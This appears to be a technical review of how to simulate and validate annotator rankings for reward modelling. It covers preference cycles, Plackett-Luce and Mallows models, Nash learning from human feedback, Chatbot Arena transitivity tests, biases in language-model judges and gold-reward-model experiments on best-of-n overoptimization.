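| Responses | Impartial culture | Rotated orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |
| 4 | 89% | 63% |
| 16 | 57% | 18% |
| 64 | 32% | 5% |
| 256 | 17% | 1% |

The halving rule is inaccurate for short lists. Going from four responses to 16 reduces the chance under impartial culture by only about a third. Rotated orders are a convenient stress test for experiments that need many cycles. Cycles don't require close votes. With rotated orders of 16 responses, each annotator prefers a given response to the next one around the circle with probability 15/16.

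A Condorcet winner exists more often under more realistic preference models than under impartial culture. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations with 15 voters whose preferences came from a Euclidean model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with 50. Under impartial culture, 50 responses have a Condorcet winner only 35% of the time, even with three annotators.

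The requirement that the weights stay bounded matters. If every response after the first has a reward 1 lower than the one before it, each annotator ranks the best response first with probability at least 0.632. For any list length, at least two of three annotators then rank it first at least 69% of the time, which makes it the Condorcet winner. So a list can be almost certain to contain a cycle and still usually have a Condorcet winner.

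Mallows rankings behave similarly. At φ = 0.5, each annotator ranks the best response first at least half the time, so with three annotators it is the Condorcet winner at least half the time, however long the list is. With a fixed norm-φ, this guarantee disappears as the list grows, which fits the simulations by Boehmer and colleagues described earlier.

### What the simulations tested

Liu and colleagues checked their predicted rate by simulation, using three to six annotators and between 100 and 400 responses. The first response had a reward between 0 and 0.5, and all the others had 0. For each setting, they drew a million profiles and recorded how often the first response was the Condorcet winner. The results followed the predicted rate closely.

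This confirms the formula only for annotators who barely agree. Even at the highest setting, an annotator prefers the special response to any other only 62% of the time, and the other responses are all tied in quality. The simulations also measured only Condorcet winners, so they don't show how fast cycles appear. A test closer to reward modelling would use four to 16 responses with rewards from a gold reward model and also count cyclic triples.

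They also show that the chance of a Condorcet winner still goes to zero when some annotators don't fit the model. These annotators can rank the responses in any way, provided that they are a small enough minority and choose their rankings independently of the others. For example, two out of seven annotators can do this.

### More annotators can remove the cycles

In all these theorems, the number of annotators is fixed while the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) misstates the result as one about a growing pool of annotators. That version cannot hold even under impartial culture, where the chance of a cycle among three responses never exceeds 8.8%.

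If the number of responses is fixed and their Plackett-Luce rewards all differ, adding annotators makes cycles disappear, because the majorities settle into the true order. The number of annotators needed depends on the smallest reward gap. For a gap of 1, 11 annotators get the majority right about 95% of the time, but for a gap of 0.1 this takes about 1,080. Long lists with bounded rewards contain many gaps much smaller than 0.1, so a fixed group of annotators eventually fails to prevent cycles as responses are added.

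Under impartial culture, there is no true order for majorities to converge on. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives the limiting probability of a Condorcet winner for a fixed number of candidates as the number of voters grows, and finds that this limit is already very accurate for small odd numbers of voters. For three responses, the limit is 91%. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, let the numbers of candidates (n) and voters (m) both grow and proved that the probability still goes to zero when m is much larger than n⁴, which is 65,536 for 16 responses.

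Some cycles also persist with any number of annotators because they reflect real disagreement. If a population divides equally between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Asking more people only makes the estimates of these proportions more precise. Researchers who want to study lasting cycles should build them into a mixture of groups like this one, because the cycles produced by reducing the number of annotators in a Plackett-Luce simulation are sampling noise.

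### What follows for reward models

If annotators follow a Plackett-Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers A to B is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so a reward model with the true rewards represents every pairwise preference in the population perfectly. The cycles in Liu and colleagues' theorems arise because three or five annotators are a small sample, and a good reward model should ignore them like any other labelling mistake. Under this assumption, the theorems don't support the paper's inference that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences.

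The inference is stronger if the few annotators are the only people whose preferences matter, or if the population has a cycle. Neither theorem shows that populations have cycles. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a review that examined 37 empirical studies and found cycles possible but probably not widespread.

A single cycle may also reduce a reward model's agreement with annotators very little. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which 51% prefer A to B, 51% prefer B to C and 54% prefer C to A, while D beats A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51%. Always predicting the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen annotator 52.0% of the time, averaged over the six pairs. Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to these preferences give the order D, C, B, A. This order contradicts two majorities, but it matches a random annotator 51.3% of the time and puts D, the Condorcet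 winner, first.

Cycles with larger margins are more harmful, partly because the fitted rewards then depend on which pairs the developer collected. In the population split into thirds, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair give A, B and C equal rewards. If nobody compares A with B, the remaining majorities favour B over C and C over A, so the fitted order is B, C, A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar example to show that the best response according to RLHF can change with the choice of pairs.

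In their discussion, Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of the gap between theory and practice. Annotators usually rank only a few responses, and developers stop training before the language model has fully optimised the reward. The paper argues that the limits are still informative about what each method can achieve, and that the case against reward models is stronger with real people because they are less consistent than the paper's model assumes. It leaves open how large the errors from cycles are, which is the figure a developer would most need.

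A follow-up from the same group is more favourable to reward models. Developers usually collect at most one label for each pair, and in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model trained on such labels still ranks a Condorcet winner first when one exists, even if other responses form cycles. The same holds if several annotators judge each pair and the developer trains only on the majority's choice (a later section covers the connection to voting rules). With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is a single person's answer, so the response that wins all its comparisons in the data may not be the one that most of the population prefers.

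### Learning preferences between pairs

Liu and colleagues recommend more work on methods that don't use a reward model. Their main example is from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), which replaces the reward model with a preference model. Given a prompt and two responses, the preference model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't give each response its own score.

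Training then becomes a game between two language models. Each tries to produce responses that the preference model favours over the other's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no alternative beats more than half the time:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here π and π′ are the two language models, each described by how often it gives each response. In practice, the preference model's output is the reward used to update one model, and its opponent is a mixture of current and earlier versions.

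An example adapted from Munos and colleagues shows how the Nash equilibrium differs from RLHF. Three groups each care about only one pair of answers and are indifferent about the others. The first group (30% of the population) prefers B to A, the second (35%) prefers A to C, and the third (35%) prefers C to B. A wins slightly more often overall than B or C, so a reward model scores it highest and a fully optimised language model always answers A. The Nash equilibrium gives A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%. If the first group grows to 40% and the others shrink to 30% each, RLHF switches entirely from A to B, while the equilibrium changes only gradually.

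Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses developers sampled for training. A reward model's score for a response summarises how it compares with the others in the training data, so the score can change when those others change. A preference model takes both responses as input and compares them directly.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium always gives the same response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. They argue for Nash learning because winners become rare in long lists, so the trained model will usually vary its answers and leave room for minority views. But if 51% of annotators prefer one response to every alternative, Nash learning always gives that response, and the preferences of the other 49% are not reflected. Even without a winner, it can leave out a response that belongs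 to a cycle. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the fourth.

Nash learning also doesn't reproduce how opinion is divided. If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, a developer might want the model to answer A 70% of the time, but at the equilibrium it always answers A. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), another follow-up from the group, proves that no smooth transformation of the preference probabilities can make the equilibrium match such proportions in general. It also warns that several current preference models lack a symmetry the theory requires, which is that the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A add up to 1. A neural network can violate this by giving inconsistent answers when the two responses swap places.

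Finding the equilibrium is also hard, because two models that keep adapting to each other may never settle. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a more stable training method, proves that it converges with high probability, and applies it to language models. Synthetic rankings are useful for testing such methods because a researcher can build in a cycle with known margins, calculate the exact equilibrium, and measure how close the trained model comes to it.

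## Checking synthetic rankings against human ones

Researchers can test whether simulated annotators resemble people by comparing their rankings with a sample of human ones. Most published evidence on rankings comes from sport, sushi preferences and elections. Studies of language model output mostly compare whole models across many prompts, and few show how several people rank the same three or more responses to one prompt.

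### A procedure

1. **Split the human rankings.** Use about 80% to fit the model and hold back the rest. With many annotators and a fixed set of items, hold back annotators. With a gold reward model, hold back prompts, because the main quantity to fit is the temperature, which has to work for new prompts.
2. **Fit several models.** *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a free package that fits Plackett-Luce and can also look for subgroups of annotators with different preferences.
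3. **Simulate the held-back part many times.** Keep the same number of responses and annotators for each prompt.
4. **Compute the same statistics on the human and simulated rankings.** If the human value lies outside almost all the simulated ones, the model is wrong in that respect.

| Statistic | What to compute | What a mismatch suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out likelihood | Average of −ln(probability) over the held-back rankings | The model lacks some structure, or the fit failed |
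| Reversed share | How often two annotators order a pair differently | The overall noise is too high or too low |
| Spread of first choices | Each response's share of first places | The noise is in the wrong part of the list |
| Transitivity violations | Majority cycles and failures of strong stochastic transitivity | Preferences don't follow a single score |
| Clustering | Whether two groups predict held-back rankings better than one | Annotators differ in taste |

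A lower likelihood score is better. Impartial culture always scores ln(n!), which is 3.18 for four responses. Plackett-Luce and Mallows both include impartial culture as a special case, so with enough data either model, once fitted, should do at least as well.

Nobody knows the true order of human data, so the share of reversed pairs has to be measured indirectly. If all annotators share one order and each independently reverses a given pair with probability q, two of them disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). Counting disagreements between annotators therefore gives an estimate of q without estimating the order first.

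First choices can differ greatly between models with the same reversed share. With four responses and a reversed share of 25%, the best response gets 57% of first places in a Mallows model. If the best response gets every first place and the other three are tied, the reversed share is also 25%, because three of the six pairs are ordered at random. If everyone ranks one response last and the other three are tied, the share is still 25%, but each of the three gets a third of first places.

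Cycles need to be counted separately for each prompt. For language-model judges, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) divides the number of cyclic triples for each prompt by the number of possible triples. When each human annotator ranks all the responses, cycles can appear only in the majority preferences, and small groups of annotators produce some by chance. The simulated profiles show how many to expect.

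The clustering check works only if the data show which rankings came from the same person. Otherwise, pooled choices from two opposed groups can look like the choices of one careless group.

### Sushi, elections and motor racing

In *Learning Rich Rankings*, Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023) ran the likelihood check on several well-known collections. They fitted each model to four fifths of the rankings and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been scored. They tested Plackett-Luce, Mallows and their own model, contextual repeated selection (CRS). CRS builds a ranking from the top down, like Plackett-Luce, but an item's chance of being picked next also depends on which other items remain.

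| Data | Plackett-Luce | CRS (largest version) | Mallows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | 14.24 | 13.47 | 22.23 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 | 11.65 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 | 7.21 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 | 11.85 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | 238.5 |
| PrefLib, complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.54 | 7.05 |

The sushi data contain 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, for which impartial culture scores 15.10. On average, Plackett-Luce gives a real ranking about 2.4 times the probability that impartial culture does, and CRS gives it about 5.1 times. Plackett-Luce therefore captures some of what people agree on but misses much of the structure in their rankings. On the complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, CRS did not improve on Plackett-Luce.

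On the election data, Plackett-Luce predicted voters' first choices about as well as CRS did, but did much worse on the next few positions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Plackett-Luce would miss this pattern because, under the model, choosing one party's candidate first doesn't make a second candidate from that party any more likely relative to the others. The same failure could occur with chatbot answers if an annotator who puts one short answer first tends to put another short one second.

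The Mallows scores are hard to believe because a properly fitted Mallows model shouldn't do worse than impartial culture, which scores 15.10 on sushi. The fitting method used a quick approximation to find the central order and then fitted the noise. The paper acknowledges that Mallows performed poorly "at least fit this way", and the scores are probably due more to the fitting method than to the model.

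Other evidence favours Mallows. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) cites an earlier study in which Mallows recovered the consensus order of ranked potatoes more accurately than Plackett-Luce. The paper's own comparison of Mallows and Plackett-Luce mixtures gave a similar result. Neither model is better in general, so the check is still needed on new data.

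### How a map of elections measures distance

A map of elections compares whole profiles instead of single rankings. Each point is a profile, and similar profiles lie close together. If real profiles lie among those generated by a particular model, that model produces roughly realistic data.

Names can't matter in this comparison, because sushi and racing drivers have nothing in common. The most precise measure pairs up the items and annotators of two profiles in whatever way makes the total swap distance between their rankings smallest. Finding the best pairing takes too long for more than a few items, so Szufa and colleagues introduced a faster measure, the positionwise distance. It starts from a table of how often each item appears in each position. For the three annotators in the first section, who ranked A, B, C; B, C, A; and A, C, B, the table is:

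| Position | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

To compare two profiles, a program matches their columns and calculates the distance between the two tables. Moving a share s by k positions adds s × k to the distance. If everyone ranked A first, A's column would be 1, 0, 0. Reaching that column requires moving 1/3 up two positions, which adds 2/3. The other two columns also add 2/3 each, so the distance from perfect agreement is 2. The distance from a profile in which every ranking is equally common is only 2/3, so these annotators are much closer to that profile than to perfect agreement.

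Four artificial profiles serve as reference points. In the identity profile, everyone has the same ranking. In the uniformity profile, every ranking is equally common. In the antagonism profile, two equal camps have opposite rankings, and in the stratification profile, annotators agree only on which half of the items is better. An algorithm then places the profiles on a page as if each pair were joined by a spring whose natural length is set to the distance between the two profiles.

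The positionwise distance can miss majority cycles. Suppose six annotators are split equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each response appears in each position a third of the time, just as it would if each annotator gave a different one of the six possible rankings. The distance between the two profiles is zero, although the first has a majority cycle with margins of 2 to 1 and the second has only ties. A profile with a good position on the map therefore still needs a separate transitivity check.

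*Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* compares profiles of different sizes using another measure, DAP, which describes each profile by its diversity, agreement and polarisation. Agreement and polarisation are close to the measures described earlier. Polarisation is how much better two representative rankings fit the profile than one does. Diversity is how far annotators' rankings are from the nearest representative ranking, averaged over using one to five representatives.

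The identity profile has an agreement of 1 and a diversity and polarisation of 0. The antagonism profile has a polarisation of 1 and a diversity of 0.2. As the number of items grows, the uniformity profile's diversity approaches 1 and its polarisation approaches 0. The DAP distance between two profiles is the straight-line distance between their diversity, agreement and polarisation values.

These numbers are unreliable when few people rank each list. The three annotators above have a polarisation of 0.44, because two representatives are almost enough to match three people exactly. A researcher with three annotators per prompt should compare their profiles only with synthetic profiles of the same size.

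### Where real profiles fall

Earlier maps used PrefLib data that researchers had preprocessed into profiles with ten candidates and 100 complete votes. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* maps a large part of PrefLib without preprocessing. Its profiles have from 3 to about 2,600 candidates and from 4 to about 64,000 voters, many of whom ranked only their favourites.

Most of the real profiles lie among those from three kinds of model:

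| Model | Settings that resemble most real profiles |
| --- | --- |
| Mallows | norm-φ from 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Urn | α from 0.2 to 0.5, or up to 2 to include rarer profiles with large identical blocs |
| Euclidean | Points spread evenly in a cube with 2 to 10 dimensions |

The Mallows range corresponds to reversed shares of 10% to 35%, well below the 50% of impartial culture. Figure skating, Formula 1 and country rankings lie close to the Mallows profiles, as expected when judges or races measure roughly the same quality. Few real profiles show much polarisation. The mild exceptions include search-engine results with only four rankings each, some film rankings with three or four titles, and elections for president of the American Psychological Association, where academics and clinicians have somewhat different interests.

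The urn result contradicts two earlier papers that argued urn profiles were unrealistic, including the one by Faliszewski and colleagues on diversity and polarisation. The new map is better evidence about PrefLib as a whole because it includes more datasets and doesn't require filling in missing votes. But DAP reduces each profile to three numbers, and an urn profile can match real data on those while differing in other ways. Urns still produce too many identical rankings. At α = 0.2, 1,000 annotators give at most about 27 different rankings on average, so a match on the map doesn't justify using urns to study how often people give the same ranking.

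One area of the map contains many real profiles but none from the tested models. The paper doesn't identify a model that would generate profiles there. An experiment that uses only Mallows, urn and Euclidean data may therefore miss some common kinds of disagreement, even those found in elections and sports.

Incomplete rankings can also mislead. When the researchers removed each item from each ranking at random with probability 0.5, synthetic profiles of all kinds ended up close to uniformly random. If annotators skip responses at random, a group with strong shared preferences could therefore look as if it had almost none. Cutting off the bottom half of every ranking distorted the profiles much less.

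We can learn little about rankings of chatbot answers from these maps. The most widely used real dataset in the voting experiments that Boehmer and colleagues surveyed contains rankings of sushi, and the football, Spotify and cycling data in the section on noise are no closer to rankings of several responses to a prompt.

### Votes that rank language models

Chatbot Arena is a website where people see two anonymous models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. It provides far more human votes than any other source here, but the votes rank models rather than responses to one prompt. Overall preferences between models can form a cycle even when preferences on each kind of prompt are transitive. For example, people might prefer model A to B to C on coding prompts, B to C to A on stories, and C to A to B on mathematics. If each kind of prompt is equally common, the combined votes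 would favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, although a reward model that sees the prompt could represent every preference.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three early models in 33,000 Arena conversations. People preferred gpt4all-13b-snoozy to RWKV-4-Raven-14B, RWKV-4-Raven-14B to chatglm-6b, and chatglm-6b to gpt4all-13b-snoozy. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists the same three models as a violation of weak stochastic transitivity in Arena data, and a different triple as a violation of the strong version. One model still beat all the others, so the data had a Condorcet winner. The 20 models form 1,140 triples, so a single cycle could easily be due to sampling error.

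Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, counted cycles in two datasets. Arena, with 57 models and 244,978 comparisons, had 393 cyclic triples (1.3% of all possible triples). SLAM, a smaller evaluation with 11 models and 2,858 comparisons, had 19 out of 165 (11.5%). If every majority were a coin flip, 25% of triples would be cyclic on average.

They then applied a standard test and concluded that the inconsistencies were statistically insignificant. But the test only measures whether there are fewer cycles than random choices would produce. Passing it rules out purely random judges, but many real cycles could remain. The higher rate in SLAM may also be mostly noise. SLAM has about 52 comparisons per pair of models, so a model that people prefer 55% of the time would win less than half of the comparisons in about a fifth of samples.

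*Game Arena* (2026) shows how strongly the number of cycles found depends on the amount of data. It analysed 31,472 games of Werewolf between eight language models. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while the full dataset contained none. These are game results rather than human votes, but any set of pairwise comparisons can contain cycles that disappear with more data.

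Most transitivity tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset usually passes. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts from the hypothesis that transitivity fails somewhere and rejects it only if the data provide enough evidence. The test finds the triple closest to violating transitivity, then measures how much worse the data fit if that triple does violate it.

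The closer the votes are, the more comparisons the test requires. At the 5% significance level, the formula requires about 105 comparisons per pair if the better item wins 60% of comparisons in every pair, and about 420 if it wins 55%. These numbers are the same whether there are three items or 15. Toyoda has applied the test only to simulated data, so the results provide no evidence about human votes. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which the Arena data don't have.

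### Similar models and the Bradley-Terry formula

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed test of Bradley-Terry on Arena votes, found a clear failure that doesn't involve cycles. It used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to check whether two models' results against other models predict how they do against each other. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 non-tied votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

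This was typical of related models. To measure the effect, the researchers multiplied the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor k, with k = 1 for models from different labs:

| Relationship | k in 2023–24 votes | k in 2025 votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.17 |

With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The 2025 dataset is much smaller, so its separate estimates are uncertain. The size of the effect for versions also depends on how ties are counted. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, k for 2023–24 falls from 1.37 to 1.19.

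Bradley-Terry worked well for unrelated models. The log-odds of their direct results rose almost one-for-one with the log-odds predicted from results against shared opponents, with a slope of 0.99. Correcting for related models left the order of the leaderboard almost unchanged. A simulation can probably ignore relatedness between models if it needs only a plausible order, but not if it needs accurate odds between similar models.

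Correlated noise would explain the pattern. If two models' answers share most of the features that annotators over- or underrate, those errors cancel when people compare them, and the remaining difference in quality counts for more. With normally distributed noise of equal size,

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' noise and ρ₀ is the correlation for unrelated models. If ρ₀ is 0, k = 1.37 implies ρ = 0.47. A researcher can reproduce this by giving related items a shared noise term in addition to their separate ones. The resulting rankings no longer follow Plackett-Luce exactly. Bakshi and colleagues note that differences in taste between voters could produce the same pattern, and Arena votes can't distinguish the two explanations.

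The effect can also break strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A and B are versions of one model, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and C is an unrelated model with a score of 0. With k = 1.37 for the related pair, A beats B 66.5% of the time and B beats C 52.5% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, A should beat C at least 66.5% of the time, but it does so only 64.6% of the time. These preferences don't form a cycle, so a check that counts only cycles would miss the violation.

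The same may apply to responses, which matters for reward models because developers often sample several responses from one model. In human comparisons of text summaries, Bakshi and colleagues estimated k = 1.17 for two summaries from the same model, but the training portion of the data didn't show the effect on its own. They treat the extension to reward models as a hypothesis, which seems right given this mixed result.

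### People judging the same responses

Human agreement rates give a rough idea of how much noise to simulate. *Aya Model* (2024) had people repeat earlier human comparisons of two models' answers to 100 prompts in several languages. The two sets of judgements agreed 67.4% of the time on average, ranging from 57% in Serbian to 77% in Russian. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement.

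Annotators disagreed 32.6% of the time. We can convert this rate into a reversed share if we treat every judgement as a choice between two answers and assume that annotators share one order. If all pairs are equally hard, solving 2q(1 − q) = 0.326 for the reversed share q gives about 20%. At the other extreme, some pairs are obvious to everyone, and annotators choose at random on the rest, disagreeing half the time. These random choices would then make up about 65% of pairs, and the reversed share would be about 33%.

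The range of 20% to 33% corresponds to a norm-φ of roughly 0.4 to 0.65, which lies within the range for most PrefLib profiles. It is reasonable for simulations, but only as a starting point. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste, and responses from current models may be harder to tell apart than those from 2024. Two responses from the same model may also be closer in quality than responses from two different models.

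Annotators seem to disagree more about good responses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two trained annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, using detailed criteria and a reference answer. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by two points or more about 17% of the time. Agreement was highest for the worst responses and fell steadily as quality rose. This favours Plackett-Luce, which, unlike Mallows, allows large gaps in quality at the bottom of the list and small ones at the top.

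These studies used pairs or separate scores, so they can't directly test a model of whole rankings. The PRISM dataset comes closer, because 1,396 people rated two to four answers from different models on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues found that ratings of answers from related models tended to rise and fall together, even after accounting for other differences. The correlation was 0.50 for versions of one model and 0.14 for unrelated models. This directly supports the idea that noise is correlated in human judgements of answers to one prompt.

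If that correlation affected choices, adding a near-copy of an answer should take first-place rankings mainly from the answer it resembles. In PRISM, this was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1. People also chose more decisively between related models in MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons between randomly paired responses. There, k was 1.47 for different sizes of a model, but the dataset had too few comparisons to confirm the effect. PRISM can't be used to measure how often people agree on a whole list, because participants wrote their own prompts and so judged different responses.

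OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and judged by volunteers, has several people's rankings of the same replies. According to *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), at least three annotators evaluated each message, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule called Ranked Pairs. A researcher checking a noise model needs the separate rankings, since merging them removes the disagreement the model is supposed to reproduce.

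Three rankings are too few to fit a separate model to each prompt, but researchers can pool simple statistics across prompts, such as how often all three annotators choose the same favourite from four responses. A Mallows model with a reversed share of 25% predicts a rate of about 20%. The rate would be 11% if three responses were tied and nobody would choose the fourth, and 100% if everyone recognised the same response as the best. Comparing the human rate with simulations would show whether the model produces the right amount of disagreement about the best response, which matters more for best-of-n than the order of the worst ones.

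### Language-model judges are a poor substitute

Calibrating simulated annotators to a language model's choices costs less than collecting human rankings, but it is risky because language models make systematic errors that can look like ordinary noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four categories: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people to sacrifice in a self-driving car dilemma. They repeated each comparison with different wordings and in both orders.

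For each triple, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then compared the average shortfall with what a single noisy ranking would produce. The violations were too large for a single ranking in nearly every combination of model and category. They remained significant in all combinations when the researchers kept the wording and presentation order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

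The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own order and a chance of answering at random. On pairs not used for fitting, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single order in most cases. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed to switch between orders, one placing Denver third by population among the 50 cities and another placing it 41st, which an annotator with one true order and independent mistakes wouldn't do.

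Having several orders doesn't explain all the violations, however. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted mixture had only one order in three of the four categories, even though the transitivity test had rejected the hypothesis of a single order in those categories too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce patterns similar to those of several orders. None of the four categories consists of responses to a prompt, so the violations may be larger or smaller in models that judge chatbot answers.

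Human choices in the car dilemmas also split into groups. The largest group, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% followed a third pattern. Modeling real people's choices can therefore require a mixture too, at least on moral questions, where lasting disagreement is unsurprising.

Response order is a major problem when models judge actual responses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models' intransitive choices were strongly associated with differences caused by position. The judge studied in *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgements. Showing each pair in both orders removes the advantage of the first response but makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. If a judge picks the first of two equally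 good responses 90% of the time, its fitted sensitivity falls to about 36% of the true value. A Plackett-Luce temperature set from those choices would be almost three times too high.

Repeated judgements can also be unstable. *Are You Sure?* (2024) had a language model rank the same sets of responses five times. Only 8.4% of top responses came first every time, while 20.2% of bottom responses came last every time. The human annotators who scored responses from 1 to 5 were also more consistent about the bottom responses than the top ones.

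Language-model judges are more useful for controlled tests that would require too many human judges. Bakshi and colleagues had four language-model judges choose among two or three answers to each of 200 prompts, then replaced an unrelated answer with one from a model closely related to the model that wrote another answer on the list. Under Plackett-Luce, this replacement doesn't change the odds between the other two answers. But if the replacement were an exact copy and all the answers were equally good, the log-odds should shift by ln 2, or 0.69.

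The observed shift was 0.10 when the researchers pooled all prompts, and 0.03 when they compared choices within each prompt, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Some of the pooled shift probably arose because related models tend to do well on the same prompts. Two of the four judges still showed a clear shift within prompts. For these judges, Plackett-Luce was usually a good approximation for different answers to one prompt, even from related models. Running the same test with people would require several annotators to choose from each version of the list.

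## Labelling responses with a gold reward model

Researchers who need real responses with a known true reward can label them with a gold reward model instead of a language-model judge.

### The procedure

Most experiments follow the same six steps:

1. **Sample responses.** Take a set of prompts and draw two or more responses to each from a language model. Discard identical pairs.
2. **Score them.** The gold reward model gives each response one number. It is usually much larger than the proxies, to imitate the complexity of human preferences, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains.
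3. **Turn the scores into labels.** Mark one response in each pair as preferred, with or without noise. For whole rankings, add Gumbel noise to the scores and sort.
4. **Train a proxy reward model.** It learns from the labels alone and never receives the gold scores.
5. **Optimise against the proxy.** Use best-of-n or reinforcement learning to find responses that the proxy scores highly.
6. **Measure the gold reward of those responses.** Subtract the average gold reward of an ordinary response and divide by the standard deviation, so that results with different gold models are comparable.

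For best-of-n, a single pool of N scored responses is enough to test every n up to N. Instead of repeatedly drawing n responses, Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues average over all possible subsets of size n. If i is a response's position when the pool is sorted by proxy score, its chance of being the best in a random subset is

C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each chance by the response's gold score and adding up the results gives the expected gold reward. The estimate is least reliable at n = N, where there is only one subset and the result for each prompt depends on a single response.

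These experiments can need little compute. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ran more than 12,000 experiments for *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* by converting each response into a list of numbers once and training small proxies on the stored lists. Repeating all of them takes about 6,000 hours on a single processor core, or about two days on a 128-core machine.

| | Gao and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues |
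| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold reward model | 6B parameters | Existing open models | 70B parameters |
| Proxies | 3M to 3B parameters | Small networks and decision trees | 0.6B to 4B parameters |
| Wrong labels | None | 5% to 38% | None or 33.6% |
| Training comparisons | Up to 90,000 | 5,000 to 40,000 | 600 to 300,000 |
| Largest best-of-n | 60,000 | 500 | 8,192 |

### Choosing the label noise

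The simplest method is to label without noise, so the response with the higher gold score always wins. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random from the gold model's probabilities but got noisier results. Noiseless labels don't record how much better the winning response is, so the proxy's scores imply the wrong win probabilities, and Gao and colleagues rescaled them after training. Rescaling doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

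A second option is to reverse a fixed share of the labels, whatever the gap. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, reversed 25% in their simulator of human feedback by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, half of which matched the original label. This also halved the cost, since the coin-toss pairs didn't need labelling. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use the same design to model an annotator who pays attention only some of the time.

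With Bradley-Terry noise, pairs with close gold scores are more likely to be mislabelled. The table compares the chance of a wrong label under each design, using a temperature of 1 for Bradley-Terry.

| Gap in gold score | No noise | 25% reversed | Bradley-Terry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0% | 25% | 48% |
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 5% |

Sun and colleagues chose Bradley-Terry noise because psychological research suggests that people confuse similar items more often. It also puts most labelling errors on pairs of nearly equal answers, where they matter least. Reversing a fixed share of labels at random is just as likely to rank a terrible answer above an excellent one as to swap two nearly equal answers.

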